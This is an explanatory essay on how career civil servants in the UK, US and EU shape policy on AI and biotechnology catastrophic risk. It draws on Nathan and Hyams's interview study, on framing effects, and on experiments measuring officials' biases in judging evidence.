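# How individual civil servants influence emerging-technology policy, and the limits on that influence

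## What do civil servants decide, and what do they only advise on?

Civil servants, or career officials, are permanent, non-partisan government employees who are hired on merit and serve whichever government is in office. Few of them have formal authority to set policy, because that authority belongs to elected politicians and their appointees. But civil servants write much of what those people read before making a decision, and then turn the decision into rules, budgets and inspections. Some of this work now concerns artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other technologies that could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could kill or ruin the lives of a large part of humanity, such as a pandemic started by an engineered virus.

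Officials who cannot make a decision may still influence it through how they describe a risk, whom they can reach and how long they keep working on the issue. Career systems that reward short stays in a post, a duty to obey, and political and economic pressures that no official controls all limit this influence. How much remains depends first on what officials can decide and what they can only advise on, which differs between the UK, the US and the EU.

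### Ministers, appointees and career officials

In the United Kingdom, civil servants advise ministers, who make the decisions. The country has around half a million civil servants, about 7,000 of them senior, according to *Appointed on merit*, an essay from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Ministers also bring in special advisers, political appointees who normally leave government with the leader who appointed them. Special advisers can give ministers political advice but cannot run a team of civil servants. Ministers also influence appointments to the top career posts. They can meet shortlisted candidates or have a competition rerun, and the prime minister makes the final choice of permanent secretary, the official who heads a department. The Institute for Government therefore describes the civil service as impartial but not independent.

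The US President appoints roughly 4,000 people, of whom about 1,200 need the Senate's approval. Appointees hold many posts that career officials would hold in the British government, so an American civil servant usually works under more layers of political appointees. In July 2025 President Trump added another class of appointee, Schedule G (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025), for people who make or advocate policy and will generally leave with the President who appointed them.

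In February, OPM (2026), the US government's personnel agency, published a final rule that puts career posts that influence policy in a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. These remain career jobs that agencies fill on merit, according to OPM's official overview, *Schedule Policy/Career*. But people in them lose rights to notice and appeal that most career staff have when an agency wants to dismiss them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. The administration has read "policy-influencing" to include people who work with unpublished draft regulations or guidance, which would seem to cover anyone who writes rules on AI or pathogens.

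So far the change has affected mainly senior staff. In *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) told agencies that on June 3 Trump had signed the order placing specific posts in the schedule. According to figures from Kupor reported by the legal publication Lawfare, the order moved about 8,000 employees, compared with a first estimate of 50,000, and 97 percent of the posts were at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Unions are challenging the schedule in court.

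The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union. Its leaders, the commissioners, are politicians nominated by the member governments, and its departments are staffed by permanent officials. Nearly every EU law has to start as a Commission proposal, which the European Parliament and the member governments then amend and adopt. This gives the unit that writes the proposal considerable influence. *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas* (Bach, 2021), a review of research on how government departments produce policy, cites work showing that the view of the unit in charge tends to prevail inside the Commission. Commission officials owe their loyalty to the Union and may not take instructions from their home governments. Officials of the United Nations or the World Health Organization likewise serve an organisation of states, but these organisations mostly recommend and persuade, and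 have far less power to make binding law.

Legislative aides work for a member or committee of a parliament. They may draft a bill or prepare questions for a hearing, but they have no part in running a department.

### One rule, from memo to enforcement

Suppose a British official works on biosecurity, and her work leads to a rule requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check every order for sequences from dangerous pathogens. The research on how officials behave during this kind of work comes from other fields.

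The civil servant first notices that some companies do not check their DNA orders, and she writes a short memo. She decides whether to write it and what to call the problem, but she cannot make anyone act on it. Agenda-setting is the stage at which government begins actively considering an issue, as when a minister asks for proposals on DNA screening by the end of the month. Ministers have little time, and senior civil servants tend to think that effective ministers concentrate on a few flagship projects, according to a study of Dutch ministers and top officials that Bach cites. Even a good memo can easily go unused until a policy window opens.

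If the minister asks for options, the official has her widest discretion, meaning her freedom to choose within the limits set by rules and superiors. She might, for instance, compare a voluntary standard with a licensing scheme and leave out a public subsidy for screening. Officials well below the top of the hierarchy do this work too. Edward Page and Bill Jenkins studied middle-level officials in Britain and found that they often started policies themselves or worked out the details of a vague instruction from above. They reason that politicians who already knew how to solve a problem would not need a policy department.

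The minister influences this work even when she has said nothing, because officials try to anticipate what she will accept. They look for clues in the general direction of government policy, their past dealings with her, talks with outside groups and their department's settled priorities. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy". In our example, the official may expect the minister to refuse a ban on home DNA synthesisers and drop it before anyone has refused it.

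Usually one unit drafts a policy and other departments check it for damage to their own interests. The business ministry, for example, will ask what screening costs companies. This is much quicker than designing a policy jointly, but Bach notes that it favours whatever option bothers the fewest people. He also warns that officials required to present several alternatives may pad the list with "straw men" that no minister would pick.

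The official drafts the advice, her seniors may change the wording, and a special adviser may influence whether and when the minister sees it. Researchers found that political advisers in Denmark and Sweden controlled officials' access to ministers, but found no evidence that the advisers restricted the options officials could consider.

The minister makes the decision. If no existing Act gives her the power to make the rule, Parliament must decide too. In Washington, a political appointee at the head of an agency would normally approve such a rule, using powers granted by Congress. The White House would review an important rule first. In Brussels, the commissioners would adopt a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member governments would decide the final text.

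A policy decision leaves many details to settle, such as how short a piece of DNA can be before it is exempt from screening, what records a company must keep and when the duty begins. In Britain, specialist lawyers draft bills on the department's instructions, so officials' answers to these questions shape the text, although the minister approves it and Parliament can amend or reject it. Officials can also have some discretion over timing. Rachel Potter found that US agencies slow down or speed up proposed rules according to the opposition they expect.

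An agency with some independence from the ministry often enforces the rules. Its staff choose which companies to inspect first and how leniently to treat violations, while ministers control the budget and courts settle disputes about what the rules mean. Countries differ in whether what agency staff learn gets back to the people who write policy. German ministries closely control agencies' access to policymaking, whereas Norway and Sweden consult their agencies openly.

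### What officials owe to the people who decide

British civil servants work under a written code that is part of their contracts and has a basis in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The UK Government's *The Civil Service code* (2015) sets out four values. Integrity means putting public service above one's own interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality means acting on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well. Special advisers must also follow the code, except for its requirements of objectivity and impartiality.

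Before ministers decide on a policy, an official who worries about a catastrophic risk must "accurately present the options and facts", including facts that weaken her own case. A briefing that mentioned only the most alarming forecast would breach the Code even if she sincerely believed the forecast. After the decision, she may not frustrate the policy by declining to carry it out. She also needs a minister's authorisation to speak to the media, and she may not disclose official information without authority, even after she leaves the civil service. If she cannot carry out an instruction and internal dissent procedures do not resolve the matter, she must resign.

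Ministers have considerable power over what these duties mean in practice. According to the Institute for Government's *Civil Service Code*, the Civil Service Commission, an independent body, can investigate a breach and publish its findings but cannot punish anyone. In September 2020 officials were unsure whether they could work on the UK Internal Market Bill, which possibly broke international law. The head of the civil service, Mark Sedwill, told them they could, because ministers, through the government's law officers, had deemed the bill lawful.

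Parliament may soon also require officials to act with "transparency and frankness". In July 2026 members of the House of Commons backed a long-delayed bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, that would create this duty, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026). The bill has since reached committee stage in the House of Lords, and the law firm Weightmans expects it to become law in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Hillsborough Law*).

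The United States has no single equivalent of the Code. Federal employees swear an oath to support and defend the Constitution, not the President, but in daily work they follow the lawful instructions of political superiors. Executive-branch ethics rules require them to act impartially and forbid using public office for private gain. The Hatch Act restricts their partisan activity, and the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 protects most of them from politically motivated hiring and firing.

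Courts are now testing how far that protection goes. In September 2026 Judge George O'Toole blocked an essay question that asked applicants for non-partisan jobs how they would advance Trump's policies (News, *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants*, 2026). The unions' lawyers counted more than 70,000 job postings with the question, including postings for crane operators and couriers of nuclear materials. OPM had defended the question as optional. In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the 1978 Act usurps presidential power. He held that firings on the President's constitutional authority alone violate both the Act and the separation of powers (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026).

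People disagree about whether officials should have influence at all. Russell Ayres, of the University of Canberra, argues in an opinion piece that governments cannot remove this influence and do harm when they try. He would give officials clear legal limits, proper skills and budgets, and accountability for results, and would ask them to strengthen the position of ministers and parliaments. The Institute for Government is stricter on one point, saying that officials may be passionate about a policy only within limits that ministers set, and should care more about accountable procedure than about any particular outcome.

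### Where officials' ideas come from

How well a government handles a risk can depend on individuals, institutions or wider society, which academics call the micro, meso and macro levels. At the individual level, an official might leave a warning out of a briefing because she thinks it will annoy the minister. At the institutional level, a department might move its staff so often that nobody remembers the last warning. At the societal level, voters and companies might want a new technology so much that any minister who slowed it down would suffer politically.

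Bach compares individual and institutional explanations for what officials propose, and favours the institutional one. He finds limited evidence that officials arrive with their own preferences or interests and propose whatever serves them. Most have no personal stake in the substance of their work, and few grew up with strong views about the issues they later handle. Organisations, however, direct their staff's attention to some problems and away from others. When the Commission moved one unit from one department to another, the unit's priorities and its dealings with outside interests changed.

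Even the cases that seem to show individual influence are mixed. Christopher Adolph found that central bankers who had come from private banking took a harder line on inflation than those from government, but he traced the difference partly to what they had absorbed in their earlier workplaces. Johan Christensen compared New Zealand, which pioneered free-market tax reform, with Ireland, which kept to a conventional tax policy. New Zealand recruited openly and concentrated economists in its finance ministry, where they formed clear ideas and pressed them on politicians. Ireland's closed service of generalists mostly took its lead from ministers. Education mattered in New Zealand because many people with the same training worked together.

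This should lower expectations of the lone official with a good idea, but it does not settle the question, for two reasons. First, Bach is asking where ideas come from, and he doubts that private preferences are the source. A policy might still have turned out differently with someone else in the post, because an official who got her idea from her department may be the person who carries it through. Second, people who join government because they fear an engineered pandemic had strong views beforehand. They are more like the "zealots" in Anthony Downs's theory of bureaucracy, who enter to achieve a policy goal, than the indifferent official whom Bach takes as typical.

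Researchers studying officials' influence have often picked cases in which officials' ideas won, which makes it hard to say when such ideas lose. The main cases concern tax, immigration and economic policy. There is much less research on catastrophic risk, mostly small studies such as Nathan and Hyams's interview study.

### Do new technologies leave officials more room?

Officials may have more influence over policy on emerging technology than on long-established issues. Parties have had decades to fix their positions on income tax, so an official who proposes to change it faces party promises, existing statutes and organised supporters. On DNA synthesis or a new kind of AI model, a party may have no position and there may be little relevant law, so fewer people will contradict whoever defines the problem first. Officials with technical expertise can also gain influence because few others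 have it. Bach describes a study by Lucia Quaglia which found that economists at Italy's central bank and economics ministry gained influence over policy partly because they had a near monopoly of technical knowledge.

This is still a conjecture. None of the studies in Bach's review compares new technologies with old issues, and several of his findings count against the idea. Departments are better at adjusting existing policies than at inventing new ones. They also tend to stay within their own policy areas, whereas AI and biotechnology involve health, defence, trade and science, and proposals that broad usually need a push from politicians. Bach tentatively suggests that political advisers pay most attention to issues that are prominent or risky for the minister. If so, an official may have the most freedom over a technology while few people care about it, and less once it becomes important.

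The scarcity of expertise may not help her either. Italy's economists worked inside the state, but where the people who understand a technology work for the companies that sell it, an official depends on them for her facts. Bach notes that units in close contact with interest groups can become uncritical advocates for them. Governments sometimes respond by setting up a new unit with its own mission and staff. This can bring in fresh ideas, provided the unit takes part in ordinary decision-making, but over time such units settle into their mission and become less inventive.

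## What do officials working on catastrophic risk say about their own influence?

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, describe interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Many doubted that governments could cope with a catastrophe, but most also named ways they had improved or could improve some part of the system. They attributed much of this to the words they chose and the people they talked to. These claims are hard to check, but the study seems to be the most direct evidence of how people in these jobs see their own influence.

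### Whom the researchers interviewed

Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams, of the University of Warwick, wanted to hear from people who might one day carry out the reforms that academics propose. Some of their interviewees worked for the UK government, the United Nations, the European Commission or the US Congress, and the others came from civil society groups and companies. Their paper calls the first group civil servants, although congressional aides work for politicians. All the interviewees had roles that covered AI or biotechnology, but some did not work directly on catastrophic threats.

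The researchers found interviewees through trusted contacts and direct approaches to organisations, then followed up referrals. Random sampling was impractical, and personal introductions gave them access to some very senior people. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and ran from late 2019 through 2020, some before the Covid-19 pandemic and others during it. The researchers asked open-ended questions about the interviewee's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance deals with those dangers, what stands in the way of better governance, and what part the public and outside groups should play.

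Nathan and Hyams then read the transcripts and labelled passages with codes, which they merged and rearranged into four broader themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government. For example, they put the codes "optimism" and "reactiveness" under "scepticism". This method can show what views exist among such people and how those views are connected, but not how common they are. Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their 16 interviewees represent policymakers in general.

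### Waiting for the disaster

People in different organisations, working on both technologies, shared this scepticism. A UN official who led policy on health security said in early 2020 that if a crisis hit the next day, it would be too late. Someone who had written AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. Several interviewees thought that governments reform only after something terrible has happened. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, a senior epidemiologist who had advised governments pointed out that the United States rethought homeland security only after the attacks of September 11, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

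Nathan and Hyams noticed a "problem-solving mindset" in several interviews. When asked about Covid-19 and future threats, for example, someone in UK research policy soon turned to practical lessons, such as keeping a small, flexible team with a direct link to central government and stopping projects when the data changed. This habit is useful for people whose job is to give ministers something they can approve, but it also leads them away from asking whether the system works at all.

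Under "realism", Nathan and Hyams collected remarks about power and incentives. The UN health official said that whatever agreements countries sign, a government whose factories make what everyone needs will serve its own citizens first, because they would punish it otherwise. An intergovernmental civil servant with high-level UN experience said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little incentive to look at risk, and that they respond to mandates from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies that want a bigger budget. The epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and America struggle to get steady funding, because their work concerns the whole population rather than particular events, and emergencies look like unpredictable exceptions.

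Yet interviewees did not accept that power explains everything. One, who had moved from government research to civil society, thought that lawmakers mostly lacked time and compared them to single parents with three jobs. If that is right, a warning may fail without any opposition because nobody had time to read it. Much of Nathan and Hyams's argument about what officials can achieve depends on this possibility.

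Some interviewees also distrusted grand designs. The UN health official said that any "lovely system" would fail because of turf battles and mission creep. Nathan and Hyams suggest, as a rough generalisation, that people who deal with specific problems every day talk less about global power politics and more about what they can add to existing practice.

### Small changes of wording

Much of the interviewees' optimism about their own influence concerned their use of language. The UN health official described a health ministry official asking the treasury for "preparedness" money. Treasury officials will want to know what the word means and what return the investment will bring, but preparedness has no standard definition that they can use. An official who knows this can make the case in the treasury's own terms. The example is plausible, and the interviewee said it came from experience. It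 explains why a request might fail but does not include a case in which better wording secured the money.

The interviewees disagreed about the term "global catastrophic risk". One said it scares senior leaders and strikes people who work on risk mitigation as too far out. This person thought "tail end risk mitigation" was closer to ideas that policymakers already had. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that in three to five years one could mention catastrophic and existential risk to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Several interviewees said that speeches and articles by famous policy figures were influential, such as those of Henry Kissinger, who wrote about AI in 2018. This suggests that a term's reception depends partly on who uses it, so a well-chosen phrase may do less for an unknown official. Experiments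 on framing can test the effect of wording more directly than interviews can.

The intergovernmental civil servant also thought that timing mattered. In their view, people can rarely make a difference once political positions have "crystallised", but someone who masters the language of a new issue early can influence how others discuss it later. This is only one experienced person's opinion, but it supports the conjecture that officials have more room to influence policy on new technologies.

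The same interviewee valued "micro-conversations" with people who might later run a sovereign wealth fund or advise a Gulf government. If a conversation slightly changed how such a person saw the world, it might eventually redirect tens of billions of dollars and be the most influential thing the interviewee had ever done, though the interviewee said they would "never know."

Interviewees also said that an initiative becomes harder to get rid of once it has money and a clear purpose, partly because officials concentrate on whatever is in front of them. The UN health official used this habit to explain why the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report and respond to outbreaks, exist even though states are supposed to be selfish and short-sighted. An interviewee at the European Commission described using foresight, the structured study of possible futures, to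 bring out the value judgements in technical work. Senior policymakers and politicians would then see that decisions they might have left to technicians were theirs to make.

The most concrete story came from an interviewee who worked to influence legislators. He persuaded a high-ranking aide to a member of Congress that some aspects of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. He said the member did not really care about these issues or understand them. He then helped the aide change a small piece of language in a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research on the subject.

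This is better evidence than the micro-conversations, because somebody changed a document and the change had a financial consequence, but the account comes from the man who did the persuading. Funding ethics research also doesn't necessarily reduce risk, and the account ends before the research begins. The aide could act in the name of a member who was content not to follow the details, whereas a career official who hid a spending commitment from her minister would be breaking the Code.

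The idea also came from outside government, and perhaps few outsiders were making such visits. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate's informal account, reports that the vast majority of the other people in AI governance whom the advocate asked had never spoken to congressional staff.

### Hope outside government

Several interviewees were confident in their own work but saw the most promising changes elsewhere. An expert on biotechnology policy imagined new forums, just short of formal regulation, where regulators and scientists could meet. The UN health official mentioned codes of conduct and standards, and thought that openness about data could encourage countries to comply even where nobody could force them. The intergovernmental civil servant believed that development banks, companies, pension funds and insurers probably made the real decisions.

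The leader of a non-governmental organisation wanted to reward scientists for working on biosafety policy, which profit and tenure give them little reason to do. This person thought scientists could solve many of the policy problems if someone gave them that incentive and brought them together with policymakers. The director of another organisation was more cautious, because businesses may move to a country with looser rules. Others complained that policymakers defer too much to technical experts, while some scientists would rather not be bothered with policy. One recalled that public concern over "gain of function" experiments, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, had surprised researchers.

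Academics who write about catastrophic risk often propose new public bodies, such as a commissioner for future generations. The interviewees did not bring up such bodies unprompted, and Nathan and Hyams wonder whether policymakers avoid the subject of reforming their own institutions. This may be partly because some of the people quoted on this theme ran outside organisations. Still, the interviewees believed they could achieve a lot inside government, so it is a little odd that they placed so much of their hope outside it.

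### Accidental neglect and political power

Nathan and Hyams sorted what they had heard into obstacles and opportunities at three levels.

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | No new ones | Individual action; helping non-governmental organisations |
| Institutional | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; marginal topics | Policy language; reform momentum; possibly institutional reform |
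| Societal | Economic competition; strategic competition | None listed |

Language is both a barrier and an opportunity because unfamiliar terms hold an issue back and familiar ones help it along. Momentum likewise protects existing policies and makes new ones harder to start. Nathan and Hyams list no opportunities at the societal level, partly because they reason that an individual or an institution would have to start any change, so they list the opportunity there instead. They did not find that nothing can be done about competition between states.

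Nathan and Hyams distinguish between neglect that insiders can correct and failures rooted in political and economic power. Governments may neglect a risk almost by accident, because everyone is busy and nobody has a good way to talk about it. Nathan and Hyams think an official who is skilled with language can correct this without confronting anyone powerful. Other failures come from economic and military competition, or from elections that push politicians towards quick results, and people who benefit from the present arrangement will resist change. They think skill with language is much less likely to overcome this resistance, and that doing so would probably require support from politicians or voters. They add that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" might hinder an official inside a ministry but help a campaigner raise public awareness.

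*Managing global catastrophic risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, similarly says that some political systems may need structural reform before they take future generations seriously, but that senior officials can start to improve their understanding of extreme risks without waiting for such reform.

The distinction is useful, but it can be hard to apply in advance. Suppose a country has no rule on screening DNA orders. Perhaps nobody in the ministry has written a memo proposing one, and a single official could make a large difference. Or perhaps companies have told the minister that they would lose business to foreign rivals, and a better memo will change little. In either case the official sees a busy minister and no rule, and she may find out which explanation is right only by trying.

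Lack of time can also have a political cause, since ministers tend to find time for what voters notice. Nathan and Hyams use overlapping categories here, listing short-term incentives as an institutional obstacle but treating electoral pressure as part of the deeper problem of power.

### Would officials know?

People commonly overrate their own part in a group effort. An official remembers the memo she wrote but may never see the other advice that reached the minister. People can also underrate their influence, because someone who changed a colleague's mind may never hear about it. To correct either mistake, a researcher would need to know what would have happened if someone else had held the post or if nobody had acted, which interviews with the people involved cannot establish.

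The way Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees probably made the answers more hopeful. People who already know researchers on catastrophic risk, and the colleagues they recommend, are likely to think that the subject matters and is worth working on. Officials who had tried and given up would be harder to find this way. Apart from the story about Congress, Nathan and Hyams also attribute their examples of influence to only five interviewees. Two had UN roles, one worked at the European Commission and one had left the civil service. The text describes none of the five as a serving official in a national government, so the discussion of influence provides little evidence about what someone in a British or American department can do.

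*Barriers to effective climate change mitigation* (Rickards, Wiseman and Kashima, 2014) is less flattering about senior decision-makers. It examines why those in Western governments and multinational companies fail to act decisively on climate change. It draws on research from several disciplines, not on interviews. Nathan and Hyams took their three levels from this article, but the two studies differ most at the individual level, where Nathan and Hyams's table lists no new obstacles.

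*Out of the shadows*, a set of slides by Rickards and Wiseman based on an article, lists many obstacles at the individual level. Decision-makers filter the evidence, avoid blame by doing nothing, and often have a narrow training in business, law or economics. Their comfortable lives insulate them from environmental damage. The list also includes "disproportionate optimism about human agency". If that applies to officials who work on AI and biotechnology, the confidence that Nathan and Hyams recorded might itself be an obstacle.

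The contrast may arise because people who are asked what stands in the way of good policy seldom name themselves, while outside reviewers can readily name decision-makers. Nathan and Hyams also wrote "no new obstacles", so they may have heard about familiar ones. Climate policy is also a harder case in some respects. Rickards and Wiseman describe a powerful and well-organised fossil fuel lobby, whereas an official working on engineered pandemics in 2020 had to worry more about indifference.

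The two studies agree more about institutions. Rickards and Wiseman list closed networks, a focus on the near term and the accumulated burden of past decisions as obstacles. They also observe that driving a major change is hard, while hijacking someone else's is easy. The congressional aide did something like this by adding a purpose to a directive instead of starting a new programme.

Nathan and Hyams quote Rickards and colleagues as saying that even well-intentioned people struggle to change much while keeping their senior positions. But the slides also say that senior decision-makers can shape the system as well as respond to it, and that the constraints they feel most are often local, such as immediate pressures and other people's expectations. On this view, a bad system consists largely of routines that people repeat without thinking. This makes accidental neglect harder to distinguish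 from entrenched power, because a powerful interest may depend on hundreds of officials following their usual routines. Rickards and Wiseman recommend applying pressure from inside and outside at the same time, and preparing enough to use an opportunity when it comes.

### What has changed since the interviews

Nathan and Hyams finished their interviews about two years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Political interest in AI then grew quickly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that in 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and discussed existential risk. His government refocused an AI taskforce on safety and held the first international AI Safety Summit that November. Career officials may have done a good deal to prepare all this, but the only people this account describes meeting Sunak are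 chief executives.

Official language also changed. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, a critical account, notes that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not include societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the language of existential risk. The US Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and RAND (2024), an American research organisation, produced a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the Department of Homeland Security. The former civil servant's hope of mentioning the subject without embarrassment had therefore partly come true, at about the time expected.

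Government interest in AI safety did not last everywhere. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* contrasts the British summit with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said that he was not there to talk about AI safety. An official who had learned to use the phrase "AI safety" in 2023 might have needed a different one two years later. If the intergovernmental civil servant was right about crystallised positions, officials may also have less room to influence AI policy now than they had in 2020, because parties and companies have taken sides.

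No later interview study appears to have asked officials how much influence they have over catastrophic risk. *Regulating Reality* (2025) reports interviews with ten policymakers in North America and Europe, but these were about synthetic media and ways to make it transparent. *Learning from COVID-19* reports interviews with 27 current and former officials from 19 countries who had been spokespeople in health emergencies or had directly advised spokespeople. Those interviews were about communication with the public, which is only one part of an official's influence.

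On biological risk, researchers have since turned mostly to scientists and other experts. *Virologist Opinions*, a study of AI and dangerous research, interviewed 21 people, found mainly through publications on virology policy. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* combined expert interviews from February 2024 with an online survey. Nathan and Hyams (2022) also followed up their first study with one on attitudes in the research community, *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy*.

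*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European experts in mid-2024, with five policymakers from the European Commission or the European Parliament in each round. The experts tended to think that the most desirable policies, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term harms than about existential risk. The experts largely agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. If so, career officials may have the most influence after the summits and votes are over, though the survey did not ask about this.

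The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers more people with government experience. The American think tank surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts between April and July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people. Respondents widely supported guardrails but had little confidence that institutions were ready to deliver them, much as Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had felt six years earlier. The published findings do not cover what respondents thought they had changed themselves.

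## How does the wording of a risk change what government does about it?

The people Nathan and Hyams interviewed believed that small changes in wording could affect what governments did. This might be true partly because officials have to decide what kind of problem they have before they can act on it. They use the description to work out which department should lead, which budget to use and which law applies. Framing means describing a problem in terms that make some causes, responsibilities and remedies more visible than others.

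### From a description to a department

Some companies sell synthetic DNA without checking orders for dangerous sequences. A British official could accurately describe this in at least four ways.

| Description | Probable lead | Tool already available | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory safety problem | Health and Safety Executive | Inspections of laboratories that modify organisms | The companies that sell the DNA |
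| A terrorism problem | Home Office | Security rules for sites that hold listed pathogens | Companies that make DNA but hold no listed pathogen |
| An export problem | Department for Business and Trade | Export licences | Orders from customers in Britain |
| A gap in industry standards | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Guidance | Companies that ignore guidance |

Britain has so far treated screening mainly as a matter of standards. In October 2024 the science department published guidance that companies follow voluntarily.

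The description of a risk matters because officials start with the powers, money and contacts they already have. Staff in the lead department will usually look first at existing law, since a new Act needs parliamentary time. They will look for an existing budget that covers the work, and consult outside groups they know. Home Office staff deal with the police every week, so they will probably think about who might misuse the DNA. Staff in the science department deal with biotechnology companies, so they will worry more about delays to honest customers. By the time a minister sees a list of options, several remedies may be missing even though nobody argued against them.

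Officials can correct a description later, but this becomes harder once colleagues have hired people and promised money based on it. Bach's example of the European Commission unit whose priorities changed after it moved to another department is consistent with this. But the move also gave the unit new superiors and colleagues, so the example cannot isolate the effect of its new label.

American policymakers have not settled on how to describe AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) identifies three prominent ways of presenting it, as an economic, a geopolitical or an ethical issue. An official who sees AI chiefly as an economic issue will tend to ask how to help companies grow. One who thinks of rivalry with China may turn to export controls, and one who thinks of ethics may worry about discrimination. An AI system that helps someone make a pathogen,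 or that escapes its operators' control, does not fit neatly under any of the three.

### Experiments on officials

Researchers have tested officials by giving them the same facts in different words. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 professional staff at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development, which then ran British foreign aid. One question described a new disease that would infect 12,000 people. Some respondents read that Treatment 1 would save 4,000 people, while Treatment 2 had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 8,000 people would die under Treatment 1, while Treatment 2 had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 12,000 would. With either wording, both treatments save 4,000 people on average.

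Among respondents, 22 percent recommended the gamble when the question was about saving people, and 65 percent did when it was about people dying. The difference remained when the researchers took account of whether respondents worked on health or had studied economics. It was close to what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found among students in 1981, so a career in policy seems to have done little to protect these officials from the effect of wording.

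The two versions were not quite equivalent, because respondents who read the one about saving people were not told that the rest would die. Banuri and colleagues think this ambiguity made the gamble more attractive, if anything. But a respondent who took "4,000 people will be saved" to mean at least 4,000 had a sensible reason to choose the safe treatment, so part of the gap may exist because respondents understood the facts differently.

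In another part of the survey, respondents read a small table of results and said which conclusion it supported. Everyone saw the same numbers, but some were told they came from a skin cream trial and others from a minimum wage study. Sixty-five percent interpreted the skin cream table correctly, compared with 45 percent for the minimum wage table. People with extreme views on inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to get the wage question right when the data contradicted their views. People may therefore read an official's evidence about a new risk less accurately if she links the risk to a topic that already divides them.

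Officials rarely decide alone, so the researchers also asked 81 economists from the British department to answer individually and then, later that day, in pairs. Accuracy on the wage question improved by 12 percent after discussion, though answering the same question twice may have helped. The gap between responses to the "saved" and "die" wordings did not shrink. Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion helps pairs notice when they have misread a table, but doesn't help in the same way with a choice between a safe treatment and a gamble because that choice has no right answer. If so, circulating a draft briefing among colleagues may remove factual errors without reducing the effects of wording.

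People who work on catastrophic risk have more reason to care whether officials respond to the size of a problem. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees, most of them fairly senior, the most they would pay to fund various hypothetical programmes. The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it achieved a final goal or only an intermediate step. They multiplied these together to measure impact, which could differ up to 1,000-fold between versions of the same programme.

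The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that a 1 percent increase in impact raised the price they would pay by about a third of 1 percent. Over the full range, a programme with 1,000 times the impact would be worth only about ten times as much to them. They responded even less to the number of people reached, with an elasticity of 0.24. Some of this weak response may be reasonable, since an official might value launching a programme for reasons unrelated to its size. But the elasticity also depended considerably on presentation. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised it by 0.26, and adding the annual cost per beneficiary raised it by 0.20, even though officials could have worked out that cost from what was already on the page.

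This result is more encouraging than the one about the two treatments, because here better presentation brought officials closer to the evidence. It suggests that a memo about a pandemic that kills a million people might have more effect if it compared the pandemic with a familiar emergency that kills a thousand. Toma and Bell did not test disasters, though, and only 13 percent of the officials they invited completed the survey.

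Estimates of rare risks are also very uncertain, and officials may not give that uncertainty its due weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest researchers and staff of aid organisations. They asked each person what effect a development programme would have, showed them new results and asked again. They then compared the answers with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief. In their model,

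new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (evidence − old estimate).

The weight *k* is 0 for someone who ignores the evidence and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. For the ideal reasoner,

*k* = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of evidence),

where variance measures uncertainty. Someone who expects a gain of 2 percentage points, reads a study that found 4 and is equally unsure of both should therefore settle on 3.

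Respondents tended to revise their estimates more when the results were better than they had expected. They also seemed to give too little weight to how imprecise the results were, though the support for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that, after six studies, a typical respondent would think a programme about 9 percent more effective than the ideal reasoner would, with a range of uncertainty 31 percent narrower. Both findings are noisy. Only 55 percent of the measured values of *k* fell between 0 and 1, and the preference for good news was not statistically significant when Vivalt and Coville analysed only those values. They found no significant difference in bias between policymakers and researchers.

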